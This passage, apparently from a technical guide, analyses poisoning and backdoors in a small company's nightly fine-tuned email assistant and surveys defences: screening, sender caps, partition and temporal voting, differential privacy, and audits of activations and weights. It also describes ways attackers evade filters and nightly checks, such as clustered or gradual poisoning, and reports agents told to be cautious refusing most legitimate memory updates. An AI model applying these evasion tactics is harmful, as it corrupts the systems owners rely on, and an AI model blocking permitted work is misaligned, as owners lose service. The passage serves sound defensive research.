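The attacker's access and the subject of the clean training explain most of the contradictions. Attackers who could adjust the model made backdoors that survived almost any later training. Attackers who could only add text did well when later training didn't cover their subject, but badly when it contradicted the poisoned text. Cui and colleagues' simple trigger also fits this pattern, because the first clean round included correct labels for the kind of review the attack targeted.

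A stranger who emails the small company can only add text. If they plant a false account number for a supplier that writes every week, training on genuine invoices will probably weaken it. A false claim about a supplier the company rarely hears from could last for months, because little in the nightly mail would conflict with it. None of these studies tested nightly updates to a personal model, so the company would have to measure for itself how quickly false claims fade.

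### Planting a harmless marker

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own training data and check which ones survive. An operator can do the same on a spare copy of the assistant by continuing the earlier test with an invented supplier.

The operator keeps planting the first marker until the copy gives the invented account number in, say, 160 of 200 answers. A second marker should test a triggered habit, such as ending an answer with a set phrase whenever an invoice contains an invented order code. The operator then stops planting both markers, continues the normal nightly updates and asks the same questions after 1, 3, 7, 14, 28 and 56 nights. A twin copy that trains on the same mail without the markers provides the baseline.

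If the count falls from 160 to 80 after 14 nights and the decline is steady, the marker has a half-life of 14 nights:

S(k) = S(0) × 2^(−k/14).

After 56 nights, about 10 of the 200 answers would still contain the number. The later measurements are needed to check this estimate, because some backdoors fade quickly at first and then level off. With 200 independent questions, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so a small difference from one night to the next is weak evidence of a real change.

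Some variations would show what drives the decay:

- One copy replays old data that includes the marker emails, and another replays only data from before the test. The difference shows how much the company's own replay keeps planted text alive.
- One copy also receives genuine-looking invoices that give a different account number for the invented supplier. If the theory about conflicting gradients is right, its marker should fade faster.
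- Some questions imitate the wording and layout of the marker emails, in case the behaviour survives only there.

Because the operator has the weights, it can also predict how each night's update affects the marker. It computes the gradient of the marker's loss, g_b, and takes its dot product with Δθ, the change the update made to the adapter. The result, g_b · Δθ, is roughly the change in the marker's loss. If it stays near zero for several nights in a row, that would explain why the marker isn't fading.

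A marker that lasts for months is strong evidence that similar planted text would last too. If the marker fades within a week, that is weaker evidence that poisoning would fade, because the operator didn't try to make the marker survive and a skilled attacker might write text that lasts longer.

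## Screening data and limiting each source's influence before training

Some planted behaviour survives later clean training, so keeping planted text out of an update is safer than waiting for its effects to fade. The choice of training target already keeps much outside text out of the loss. The small company can delay or reject some of the remaining text and limit how much each sender supplies. Some training methods have mathematical guarantees against poisoning, but most of these need far more data than one company's mail provides.

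### Labels and a waiting period

The source label that each training item gets on arrival should also record how the company verified the sender, when the assistant first saw the item and which earlier items it came from. A program can use the labels to keep certain items out of training, and the company can use them later to find everything a dishonest sender supplied. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026), a review, describes a plausible attack on the personal agent OpenClaw in which text planted in the agent's saved files can keep influencing later sessions if the system is weak at tracking where text came from, cleaning it and recovering from attacks.

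A waiting period starts on the date the assistant's own log shows it first saw an item, because a sender can write any date in an email but can't change the log. Suppose the company holds every outside item for 14 days before training on it, and the office manager discovers the attacker's fraud just after the update on day 20. The assistant has then trained on the 30 planted items from the first six days instead of all 100, and the company can delete the other 70.

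If nobody discovers the fraud, the wait only postpones the damage, and the assistant trains on the 250th planted item on day 64 instead of day 50. The company should therefore use the wait to check items, for example by phoning a supplier about changed bank details or seeing whether later invoices agree with an earlier one. It can release an item early once someone has verified it. The assistant will learn outside news two weeks late, but the loss is fairly small because it can still find the text by searching.

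### Content screening and its limits

A screening program can reject items that contain hidden text, passwords or instructions addressed to the assistant, and a second model can judge less obvious cases. Such screens work best on crude attacks. The detector Torres and colleagues tested caught most blunt orders but very few polite false statements.

Even a good screen makes many mistakes when planted items are rare. Suppose one catches 80% of planted items and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. Each night it would flag four of the attacker's five items and about 12 of the 245 genuine ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged items would be genuine. Over 50 days the attacker would still get 50 items through, which was enough to teach a model a simple triggered habit in some of the fine-tuning experiments.

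An attacker who knows how a screen works can evade it much more effectively. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters that remove unusual items from a simple classifier's training data. The filters removed items that were far from their class's average or from their nearest neighbours, departed from the main patterns in the data, or fitted a trained model badly. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

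Koh and colleagues got past the nearest-neighbour filter by placing poisoned items close together, so that none looked isolated. An attacker who sends the small company several similar emails a day creates the same kind of cluster without planning to. For filters that a few added items can't easily fool, the researchers treated the filter's rules as constraints and searched for the most damaging items that would still pass. They also found that stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its data, could make poisoning worse, because the model became less able to fit the few poisoned items separately from the rest.

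These attackers had the unusual advantage of seeing the clean training data, the test questions and the defender's training method. A stranger who emails the small company can't see its archive. Koh and colleagues also tried older attacks that weren't designed to get past filters, and the filters stopped all of them, so a filter is still useful against a careless attacker.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a language model misaligned. Some tools check an item's effect instead of its wording. Examples are Reject On Negative Impact, for spam filters, and persona vectors, which track character traits in a model's internal activity. These tools can miss a false account number because it may not affect the model's character or general accuracy.

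Screening can't distinguish a false account number from a real one based on the text alone. The company would do better to exclude all account numbers from training and have the assistant look them up in the accounting system. This would barely reduce the assistant's usefulness, since nobody needs it to memorize bank details.

### Caps on each sender

A cap limits how many items one sender can contribute, whether or not the items look suspicious. If the company accepts one item a night from each unknown sender, an attacker who sends five a day gets 50 items into training in 50 days instead of 250. But an attacker who splits the items across five addresses can still get all 250 through.

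| Rule | Planted items in 50 days, one address | Planted items in 50 days, five addresses |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 250 | 250 |
| One a night from each unknown address | 50 | 250 |
| One a night from each unknown domain | 50 | 50 if the addresses share a domain, 250 if each has its own |
| One a night from each unknown address, and two a night from all unknown senders together | 50 | Up to 100 |

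The combined limit is the only one here that extra addresses can't defeat, but it makes genuine new senders compete with the attacker for two places a night. The program should fill these places at random, because otherwise an attacker could take both every night by sending just after midnight. If 20 genuine items compete with the attacker's five, the attacker gets an average of 0.4 places a night, or 20 in 50 days. Sending 80 items a day instead of five would raise the total to about 80, but someone would probably notice that many.

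Capping the number of items each source can contribute mostly delays an attack. If a cap cuts an attacker from five items a night to one, the attacker reaches 25 items, the number that planted a backdoor in one small adapter, on day 25 instead of day 5. Reaching 2,000 documents, the lower end of the range for planting a false belief, would take more than five years instead of 400 days.

A cap should limit length, because the attack emails against SpamBayes were few but very long. It should apply to original items, before a model turns each into ten question-and-answer pairs. The company also needs a rule for when to stop treating a sender as unknown. If regular contact is enough, an attacker can earn trust by sending harmless newsletters for a few months. A better rule is to trust a sender after the company has done something an outsider can't do for it, such as adding the sender to its accounts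 as a supplier.

The limit will also exclude some genuine emails from training. If a new client sends six emails a day for two weeks, the assistant would train on at most 14 of the 84 until the company marks the client as known. The rest remain searchable.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Caps and screens reduce the number of planted items but don't measure how many the model can withstand. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that does. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines the models' answers by vote. A fixed rule assigns each item to a part based only on the item's content, so adding one item can't move any others to a different part.

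Each planted item therefore affects one model. In the worst case it switches that model's vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result can't change until the attacker has added or removed more than about

(n₁ − n₂)/2

items. (The exact limit can be slightly lower because of ties.) Even if all the models agree, the guarantee can't exceed half the number of parts. It also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison.

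More parts allow a larger guarantee but leave each model with less data. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on images:

| Training images | Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Planted or removed images that half the test answers withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
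| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are easy enough to learn from 20 examples. Photographs aren't, so with more parts the models disagreed more and the guarantee shrank.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to text. An image classifier has a few possible answers, but the same answer from a language model can be worded in many ways, so Ghitu and Wicker separated two guarantees. Stability means that the attacker can't change the output at all, and validity means that the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output.

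Suppose 100 models vote on a supplier's account number. Sixty give the real number, 25 say they don't know, 15 give an old number and none gives the attacker's. The attacker could change the answer by switching 18 votes from the real number to "don't know", but would need to switch 31 to make the attacker's number win. Validity is therefore easier to guarantee, and it is usually what the owner cares about.

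In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of an assistant calling software tools into 500 parts of 100, trained a small adapter on each part, and had the adapters vote. For the median test question, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to produce a different valid tool call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, versus 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker didn't compare this with a single adapter trained on all the data, so it's unclear how much splitting the data reduced accuracy.

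Running 500 adapters one after another on a single graphics processor increased the time per answer from 0.3 seconds to 150. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples. With enough hardware to run the adapters in parallel, an answer would again take about 0.3 seconds.

Voting can also weaken attacks that use far more poison than it is guaranteed to withstand. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data used to train three models. Splitting the data into only 20 parts provides no guarantee against that much poison, but it reduced the attack's success in every test, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%.

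To withstand 250 planted items, the small company would need at least 501 adapters that all agreed. After 50 days it has 12,500 items, so each adapter would train on only about 25. Worse, if a supplier's real account number appears in 20 invoices, at most 20 adapters would train on it, while the attacker's items could reach up to 250. A better method may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, based on a conjecture, that splitting and voting already comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that each part's model needs as little data as possible.

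The company could instead assign items to parts by sender. The guarantee would still hold, but it would limit the effect of each sender instead of each item. An attacker with five addresses could change at most five votes, however many emails the attacker sent from them, unless the attacker could also forge other people's addresses. But all the real supplier's invoices would also go to one adapter, so this arrangement suits general habits, such as recognising phishing, better than facts about one supplier.

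### Voting across time

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) builds a defence on the fact that an attacker can easily send more emails but can't send any in the past. It measures an attack by its earliness, how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, the time from its first poisoned item to its last. The guarantee covers attacks within set limits on both, however many items the attacker adds or removes. It assumes only that the attacker can't forge the dates on which items became available.

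One defence trains a new model each period only on recent data and takes a vote among the latest k models. If each model trains on n periods of data, an attack lasting τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 models. An attack that began τ periods ago can affect at most the latest τ models.

Wang and Feizi tested this on about 192,000 HuffPost headlines from 71 months, which the models sorted into 41 categories. Using 24 models, each trained on a single month, they could guarantee a sizeable share of the answers against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Overall accuracy was only slightly below the 54% achieved by a single model trained on the latest month.

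How useful older data is depends on the subject. For world news, a model trained on the latest month was right 59% of the time, compared with 26% for one trained on the latest 12 months. For travel, training on 12 months gave better results, at 62% compared with 52%.

This method suits the small company better than splitting its mail into 501 parts. A month contains about 7,500 items, which is enough for an adapter to learn something from. An attack lasting 50 days touches at most three calendar months, so it can change no more than three of the 12 monthly votes. The company would have to train each adapter from the base model, because one that continued from the previous month's adapter would carry over any poisoned training.

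The vote would also delay legitimate updates. If a supplier moves to a new office in June, the new address might not win among 12 monthly adapters until December. The company could limit the vote to questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm and the correct answer rarely changes, and use the newest adapter for everything else.

### Adding noise to training

Differential privacy was designed to stop a trained model from revealing whether any one person's data was in its training set. It adds randomness to training so that no single item can have much influence on the result. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) showed that the same property limits poisoning.

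The strength of the guarantee depends on a number ε. Changing one training item can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so changing k items can multiply it by at most

e^(kε).

Suppose ε is 0.1 and training on clean mail has a 1% chance of producing a model that recommends the attacker's product. With five planted items, the factor is e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the chance can rise to at most 1.65%. With 250 items, the factor is e^25, or about 72 billion, so the upper bound is far above 100% and the guarantee no longer limits the chance.

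In this example, the guarantee no longer limits the attacker's influence once they have planted 47 items. They reach that number on day 10, or on day 47 if a cap holds them to one item a night. The company would need an ε of 0.002 to limit the effect of 250 items as tightly as ε = 0.1 limits the effect of five. In the simplest methods, that requires 50 times as much noise, which would probably prevent the assistant from learning anything useful from 250 items a night.

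The company's pipeline can weaken the guarantee further. If it turns five planted emails into 50 question-and-answer pairs and the privacy method counts each pair as one item, the factor rises from 1.65 to about 148. Replay has a similar effect, because ε applies four times to an item that contributes to four updates.

Many practical methods for neural networks also allow a small extra probability δ that the limit fails. Ma and colleagues show that this weakens the guarantee, because an attacker with enough items might then succeed completely. In their experiments with simpler models, however, the attacks did less damage than the theory permits, so the noise may still hinder an attack even when the guarantee no longer rules out success.

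### What repeated poisoning does to a model that keeps learning

The original vote and the privacy guarantee describe one round of training, while the attacker can return every night. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse this as a game between an attacker, who alters the data in some updates to make the model as inaccurate as possible, and a defender, who decides how far each update may move the model. The defender chooses the new weights w that minimise

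loss on the new data + ½‖w − w_old‖²_H.

The matrix H sets the penalty for moving the weights in each direction. A larger H preserves more of what the model has already learned but slows new learning.

Their main negative result is that no choice of H can guarantee accurate learning if the attacker keeps pushing a fixed share of the updates in one direction. They prove it with a model that has to learn a single number. If each update keeps a share c of the old estimate, and the attacker shifts all the new data by Δ, the average error changes from m to

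c·m + (1 − c)Δ.

With a starting error of 10, a shift of 2 and c = 0.9, the error after 50 updates is about 2.04. It settles at 2 and never reaches zero. Setting c to 1 blocks the attacker's influence, but the model also learns nothing, so the error stays at 10. The same result holds for attacks whose noise averages to zero, if the noise in each update can grow with the number of updates.

The small company's attacker poisons every batch in the same direction, so no guarantee is possible against them. The damage can still be small. If only 5 of 250 items were shifted by 2, the batch average would be off by 0.04, and the model would eventually be off by the same amount. But genuine items about other subjects don't reduce the effect of a false fact about one supplier in this way.

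Hu and Duan give a guarantee for attackers who poison only a fixed number of updates, however badly. Their defence compares the last two changes to the weights, after cancelling the influence of everything before them. If the result is far above its recent average, the defender discards both updates, because the test doesn't show which was poisoned. For a simple linear model in which the attacker alters only the correct answers, the remaining error from K poisoned updates among T is at most proportional to K²/T, so twice as many poisoned updates can do four times as much harm.

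Hu and Duan tested the check on image classifiers that learned 100 tasks in sequence, 10 of them poisoned, and it caught all 10 attacks. In one of the two tests, which trained only the last layer of an existing network, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model, and accuracy alone gave little sign of the poisoning. A method that replayed clean examples resisted these occasional attacks better than one that only penalised changes to the weights, but it did much worse when the attacker constantly added carefully chosen noise. Hu and Duan derived a way to choose H that restrains the directions most sensitive to this constant noise, which reduced the loss of accuracy.

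The check would probably miss the small company's attacker, because five similar items every night never produce a peak. It tests for damage to overall accuracy. Its exact form stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights, which is over 50 billion for the 131,072 weights that adapt a single matrix in the earlier example. Approximations reduce this a great deal, but the experiments didn't cover language models.

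### The cost in lost learning

Each of these measures also keeps out some genuine information. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem for stored files on a live copy of OpenClaw. They told the agent to be cautious about changing the files that hold its memory and its owner's profile, and to wait for the owner's approval. They then sent it malicious requests to change those files, along with legitimate requests of the same form, such as noting a refund policy or a contact's details.

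Averaged over four models, the instruction reduced the share of malicious changes the agent made from 87% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of legitimate changes it made from 100% to about 6%. With GPT-5.4, the agent went from making 97.4% of the malicious changes to making none, but it made only 0.9% of the legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst, making 16.8% of the malicious changes and only 13.2% of the legitimate ones, so the instruction made it no more selective.

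The test probably overstates the burden on an attentive owner, because an agent that asked for approval and waited hadn't yet changed the file. Wang and colleagues also matched the two sets of requests in structure, which left the models little but the wording to judge by. Labels showing which requests came from the owner and which came from a stranger's email would have given the agent better evidence. The experiment concerned files, but a program that selects training items by their wording alone faces the same difficulty.

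### Choosing measures for a single user's model

A single user's model has too little data for strong guarantees against poisoning, and each rejected item is a larger share of what it could learn. But its owner knows most of the people who write to it. For example, the office manager of a small company can list its genuine suppliers in an hour, which a provider with a million customers can't do.

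The list of known people is therefore a good place to start. The company can take it from its accounts and address book before the first update, because almost everyone would otherwise count as unknown at that point. Text from people on the list can enter training after a short wait, except for bank details and other facts the assistant can look up. Text from everyone else stays in searchable storage, apart from the few items a night that the combined cap allows into training. A very cautious company could set that cap to zero and lose only the assistant's familiarity with strangers.

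An attacker may break into the account of a real supplier on the list, so caps should apply to known senders too, set somewhat above the number of items each normally sends. The monthly vote is worth its extra computation only if staff act on the assistant's answers without checking them elsewhere.

The company can measure how much these rules limit what the assistant can answer. Every month it can write 100 questions whose answers appear only in text it kept out of training, then ask the assistant with search on and again with search off. If the assistant answers 90 correctly with search and 40 without, the main drawback of the rules is the extra time and computation that searching takes. If it answers only 50 correctly with search, the company should first try to improve the search, since loosening the rules would let in more planted text along with the missing facts.

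## Auditing an update before it goes live

Any screen that lets the assistant learn will also let some planted text through, so the small company needs to find out what each update changed. The update audit compares the candidate version from the night's training with older versions of the same assistant. The easiest comparisons use a fixed set of behavioural tests and a set of questions about things an attacker would want to change. Inspecting the weights or the model's internal activity takes more work. A staged release, in which a few people try the candidate before everyone else, takes the most time.

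### Fixed tests and an attacker's questions

The fixed tests are a few hundred requests that the operator puts to both versions every night. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, measures change as the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)].

Here g(x) is what a version does with request x, such as answer it, decline it or pass it to a person. If D is 3% on 300 requests, someone has nine changes to review, some of which may be improvements. D doesn't include a change from giving a supplier's real account number to giving a false one, because both versions answered the request. The operator therefore also has to check what the answers contain.

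*RADE* recommends adding fresh requests to the fixed ones. The operator shouldn't take the correct answers to the fresh requests from the night's mail, because the attacker may have written some of it. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on corrupted pictures. The classifiers scored reasonably well on held-out pictures from the same corrupted batch and much worse on clean ones. The small company can take its answers from the accounting system instead of the mail.

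General tests seldom touch what an attacker wants, so the operator needs a separate set on payments, vendors, contacts and security settings:

- Which account do we pay this supplier into, and what should I do if they email new details?
- Who would you suggest to replace our printer company?
- What is our accountant's phone number?
- Can I turn off two-step login for a new employee who is having trouble with it?

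The operator should ask these questions with search and stored notes switched off, to see what the weights have learned, and again with both on, because that is how staff use the assistant. Scoring each subject separately also helps, because an overall score can hide differences between subjects. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual comparison of several Claude models in which database and login functions stayed stable while tasks that produce structured data changed more.

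Tests should also use the settings that staff use. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The model can reason in writing before it answers, and one test measured how often it turned down resources or access it didn't need. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful and the model reasoned first, it did about as well as a copy trained only on correct answers. With reasoning switched off, the same weights did 30 percentage points worse. An operator who audits with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money could miss a change of this size.

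### What a few hundred prompts can find

If a behaviour appears on a share p of the prompts an operator might try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent prompts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of prompts that show the behaviour | 100 prompts | 300 prompts | 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| None without an unknown trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |

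If a fraction p of ordinary prompts triggers the bad behavior, an auditor needs to test roughly 3/p randomly chosen prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. No number of ordinary prompts will reveal a backdoor triggered only by a particular odd phrase, because none of them contains the phrase.

Rewording a question doesn't make it a new one. Suppose the operator writes 50 questions and has a model word each one six ways, giving 300 prompts. If a behaviour appears on 1% of questions and depends on the subject, not the wording, the chance of catching it is about 40%, compared with 95% for 300 separate questions. Kaplan therefore treats each question and its six rewordings as a single unit. Rewording is still worth doing, because a fact the model has learned may appear in its answers to some wordings and not others.

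The table also applies only if the tester recognises the behaviour. A tester with an answer key can easily spot a false account number, but a new preference for one vendor may show only as a change in how often the assistant recommends that vendor. Detecting that change requires a different calculation.

### Telling a real change from noise

Language models vary their answers from one run to the next, so the operator should first compare the old version with itself. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of weights and settings, and two sets of answers from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The computers that run a model can also change its answers. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that someone had silently changed the infrastructure.

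The smallest change that Kaplan's method detects four times in five is 2.8 standard errors, at a false alarm rate of one comparison in 20. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the method could detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that gave the desired kind of answer 95% of the time. For a Llama model whose answers varied more, the shift had to be 8 to 11 points to be detectable.

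A 5% false alarm rate is too high for a nightly audit. A 1% rate gives three or four false alarms a year, which a small company could tolerate. But if the operator runs 20 independent tests, each with a 1% rate, at least one will raise a false alarm on 18% of nights, or about 66 nights a year, and staff will start to ignore the alarms. Keeping the whole audit at 1% means setting each test's rate to about 0.05%, which makes each test less sensitive. Even with a 1% rate per audit, a provider with a thousand personal models would get an average of ten false alarms a night.

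The operator can repeat a failed test with new questions before calling anyone. Chance alone would make a test with a 1% false-alarm rate fail twice in a row on only one night in 10,000. Requiring two failures also makes real changes easier to miss, since a change that one round catches 80% of the time would fail both rounds only 64% of the time.

### Small changes that pass every night

Suppose the assistant recommends a certain vendor in 20% of its answers about printers, and planted newsletters raise that share by half a percentage point each night. The operator asks the candidate version 200 printer questions and compares its answers with those of the previous night's version and of a version saved before the newsletters began. For each comparison, the operator sets the threshold so that two identical versions would cause a false alarm 1% of the time.

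| Night | Vendor's share of recommendations | Chance of an alarm against the previous version | Chance of an alarm against the saved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 25% | 1% | 8% |
| 20 | 30% | 1% | 39% |
| 35 | 37.5% | 1% | 91% |
| 50 | 45% | 1% | Over 99% |

After 50 nights the vendor's share has more than doubled, yet the nightly comparison is no more likely to raise an alarm than if the share had stayed the same. Even with the looser one-in-20 threshold, detecting a half-point overnight change four times in five would take about 100,000 questions. The gradual attack on network detectors relied on the same weakness.

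Comparing each update with a fixed reference version can expose gradual changes that are too small to notice from one update to the next. This takes little extra computation because the reference never changes, so the operator can collect many answers to each question once and reuse them. Some differences from the reference will be legitimate learning, so the comparison works best on questions whose answers should stay the same for years, such as whether to confirm new bank details by phone. For other questions, a person should review the differences before the operator moves to a newer reference. If the operator replaced the reference automatically every month, an attacker could keep changing the model's behavior indefinitely by staying below the monthly threshold.

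### Reading the change in a model's activations

Activations are the numbers that pass from layer to layer while a model processes text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 pieces of random web text. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference:

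δⱼ = average of (hⱼ,new − hⱼ,old).

The differences reflected the fine-tuning data even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, converting the difference into words produced "culinary", and adding the difference to the model's activations made recipes appear in answers about other topics.

The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it what each model had been trained on. The agent identified the broad subject for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, using at most five prompts per model. An agent that could only talk to the models, without seeing the results, identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

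The method depends on narrow training data. When Minder and colleagues mixed in as much unrelated web text as fine-tuning text, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the broad subject. Broad training as a chatbot left little or no trace. The small company's attacker supplies 5 of the 250 items, so the method would mostly show the operator that the assistant had trained on the company's mail.

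Persona vectors measure chosen traits, such as flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program can build one from a description of the trait in ordinary language. It collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and takes the difference between their average activations:

v = average h with the trait − average h without it.

The operator can then calculate how far an update has moved the model in that direction:

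(h_new − h_old) · v / |v|,

where both h values are averages over the same test prompts.

Kaplan took similar readings of the medical models, using another group's published code. The readings moved steadily as the share of harmful advice rose, even where reasoning kept the change out of the answers. Internal readings can therefore reveal changes that behavioural tests miss. But the operator has to choose which traits to measure in advance, and trait readings don't cover false beliefs about specific facts, such as an account number.

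Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviour without choosing a trait to test for or knowing the trigger. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect model normally works but not what it does when triggered, because the training prompts don't contain the trigger. The two models then differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

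In one test, the trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, a group that merely mentioned Harry Potter showed disagreement about six standard deviations above the average, so an auditor could have found the subject without guessing it. The method ranked relevant groups well above chance for all eight backdoored models. It would help less if the trigger were an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related subjects that could reveal it.

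For a personal model, the copy would probably also disagree with the assistant about the company's real suppliers and customers, since ordinary prompts don't mention them either. The operator would have to separate disagreements caused by planted data from those caused by things the assistant was supposed to learn. Each audit trains a model on about 40 times as many items as the nightly update, so running it once a quarter makes more sense than running it every night.

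### Searching the weights for a trigger

An operator can also examine the difference between the new and old weights directly. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, break each difference ΔW into directions, ordered by how much they contribute:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

A large σᵢ marks a direction in which training changed the model strongly. One monitoring method records the normal range of activity along the top 20 directions in each matrix examined, then flags inputs that fall outside it. Across nine backdoor set-ups, it flagged 93% to 100% of responses to triggered prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. The company's adapter has rank 16, so ΔW = BA has at most 16 directions with nonzero σᵢ per matrix, and the operator could monitor them all.

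This method works only when someone uses the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a released model than to approving a new one. The program also widens the range it treats as normal after each alarm, so a person who dismisses the first alarm may not get another.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to read the trigger from the weight change before anyone uses it. The method scores each token in the model's vocabulary by how strongly the weight change acts on it. These scores are nearly useless on their own, because clean fine-tunes of the same model tend to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tunes. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

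The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but the models had well under a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Khilar also cites work on poisoned adapters in which the AUROC for detection from weights fell from a perfect 1 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. An attacker who trains the model can penalise the telltale score during training, which defeats Khilar's method without weakening the backdoor. A stranger who only sends emails can't do that, so for the small company the size of the model is the bigger obstacle.

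Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that prompts the suspect model with the special markers that normally divide a chat into turns, which can make a backdoored model repeat fragments of its poisoned training data. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in these fragments and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random. Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

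Khilar reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Microsoft says it needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models backdoored to write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence that one of their own backdoored models had memorised its poisoned data, so in some models there may be little memorised data for the scanner to find. The small company could sensibly scan a base model before building on it. The scanner is poorly suited to detecting a false account number, which needs no trigger.

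### Agents that audit the data and the model

Most of these inspection methods assume that the auditor hasn't seen the training data. The small company has an advantage because it has that data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 the training data and the models from before and after fine-tuning, and had it score each fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight attacks and five harmless jobs, auditing each one 20 times.

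With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. An agent that could only question the two models caught 1.4%, and one that could only read the training data caught 23.1%. The agent with all the tools could use what it read to decide what to ask, for example by finding a backdoor trigger in the data and then trying it on the new model.

One attack hid harmful examples in a dataset where they made up only 1% of the entries, close to the small company's 2%. The agent could miss them when it sampled individual entries, but caught them when other models first summarised the whole dataset in pieces. With a basic set of tools, running ten audits and having another agent review them raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4% without any false alarms.

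The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, which covered only five harmless jobs. Even if the figures hold, most alarms in routine use would be false. If one update in 1,000 were poisoned, Egler and colleagues' best agent would raise about 18 false alarms for every real one. That agent was also looking for models that help with dangerous requests, so the small company would have to tell its auditor to look for senders who would profit from a change, such as a vendor whose emails keep criticising the same rival.

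### Tests on repeated updates

Only Pawlak and colleagues tested an inspection method on a sequence of updates, among the researchers discussed here. Their program saves the model before each training stage. After the stage, it measures how much the activations at each layer changed on that stage's data and keeps a running total across the layers. If the total rises more steeply than it did for an early stage that the researchers assumed was clean, the program restores the saved weights and skips the stage. The researchers call this measure a task vector, which usually means a difference in weights, but their program computes it from activations.

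The method caught 80% of stages in which every class of picture was corrupted, and 60% of those in which half the classes were. Overall, it judged 92.3% of stages correctly in the first test and 86.2% in the second, but 92% of the stages were clean, so a program that approved everything would have scored 92%. These figures imply that the method wrongly rejected about 7% of clean stages in the first test and 12% in the second. With nightly updates, that would be 24 to 42 false alarms a year.

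The attacks were also far heavier than the small company's. They had little effect unless the attacker corrupted nearly every picture in the classes they chose, whereas the company's attacker supplies 2% of each batch. The other methods have a different gap in their evidence:

| Method | Tested on | Tried on a sequence of updates? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, Minder and colleagues | 33 language models with narrow training | No |
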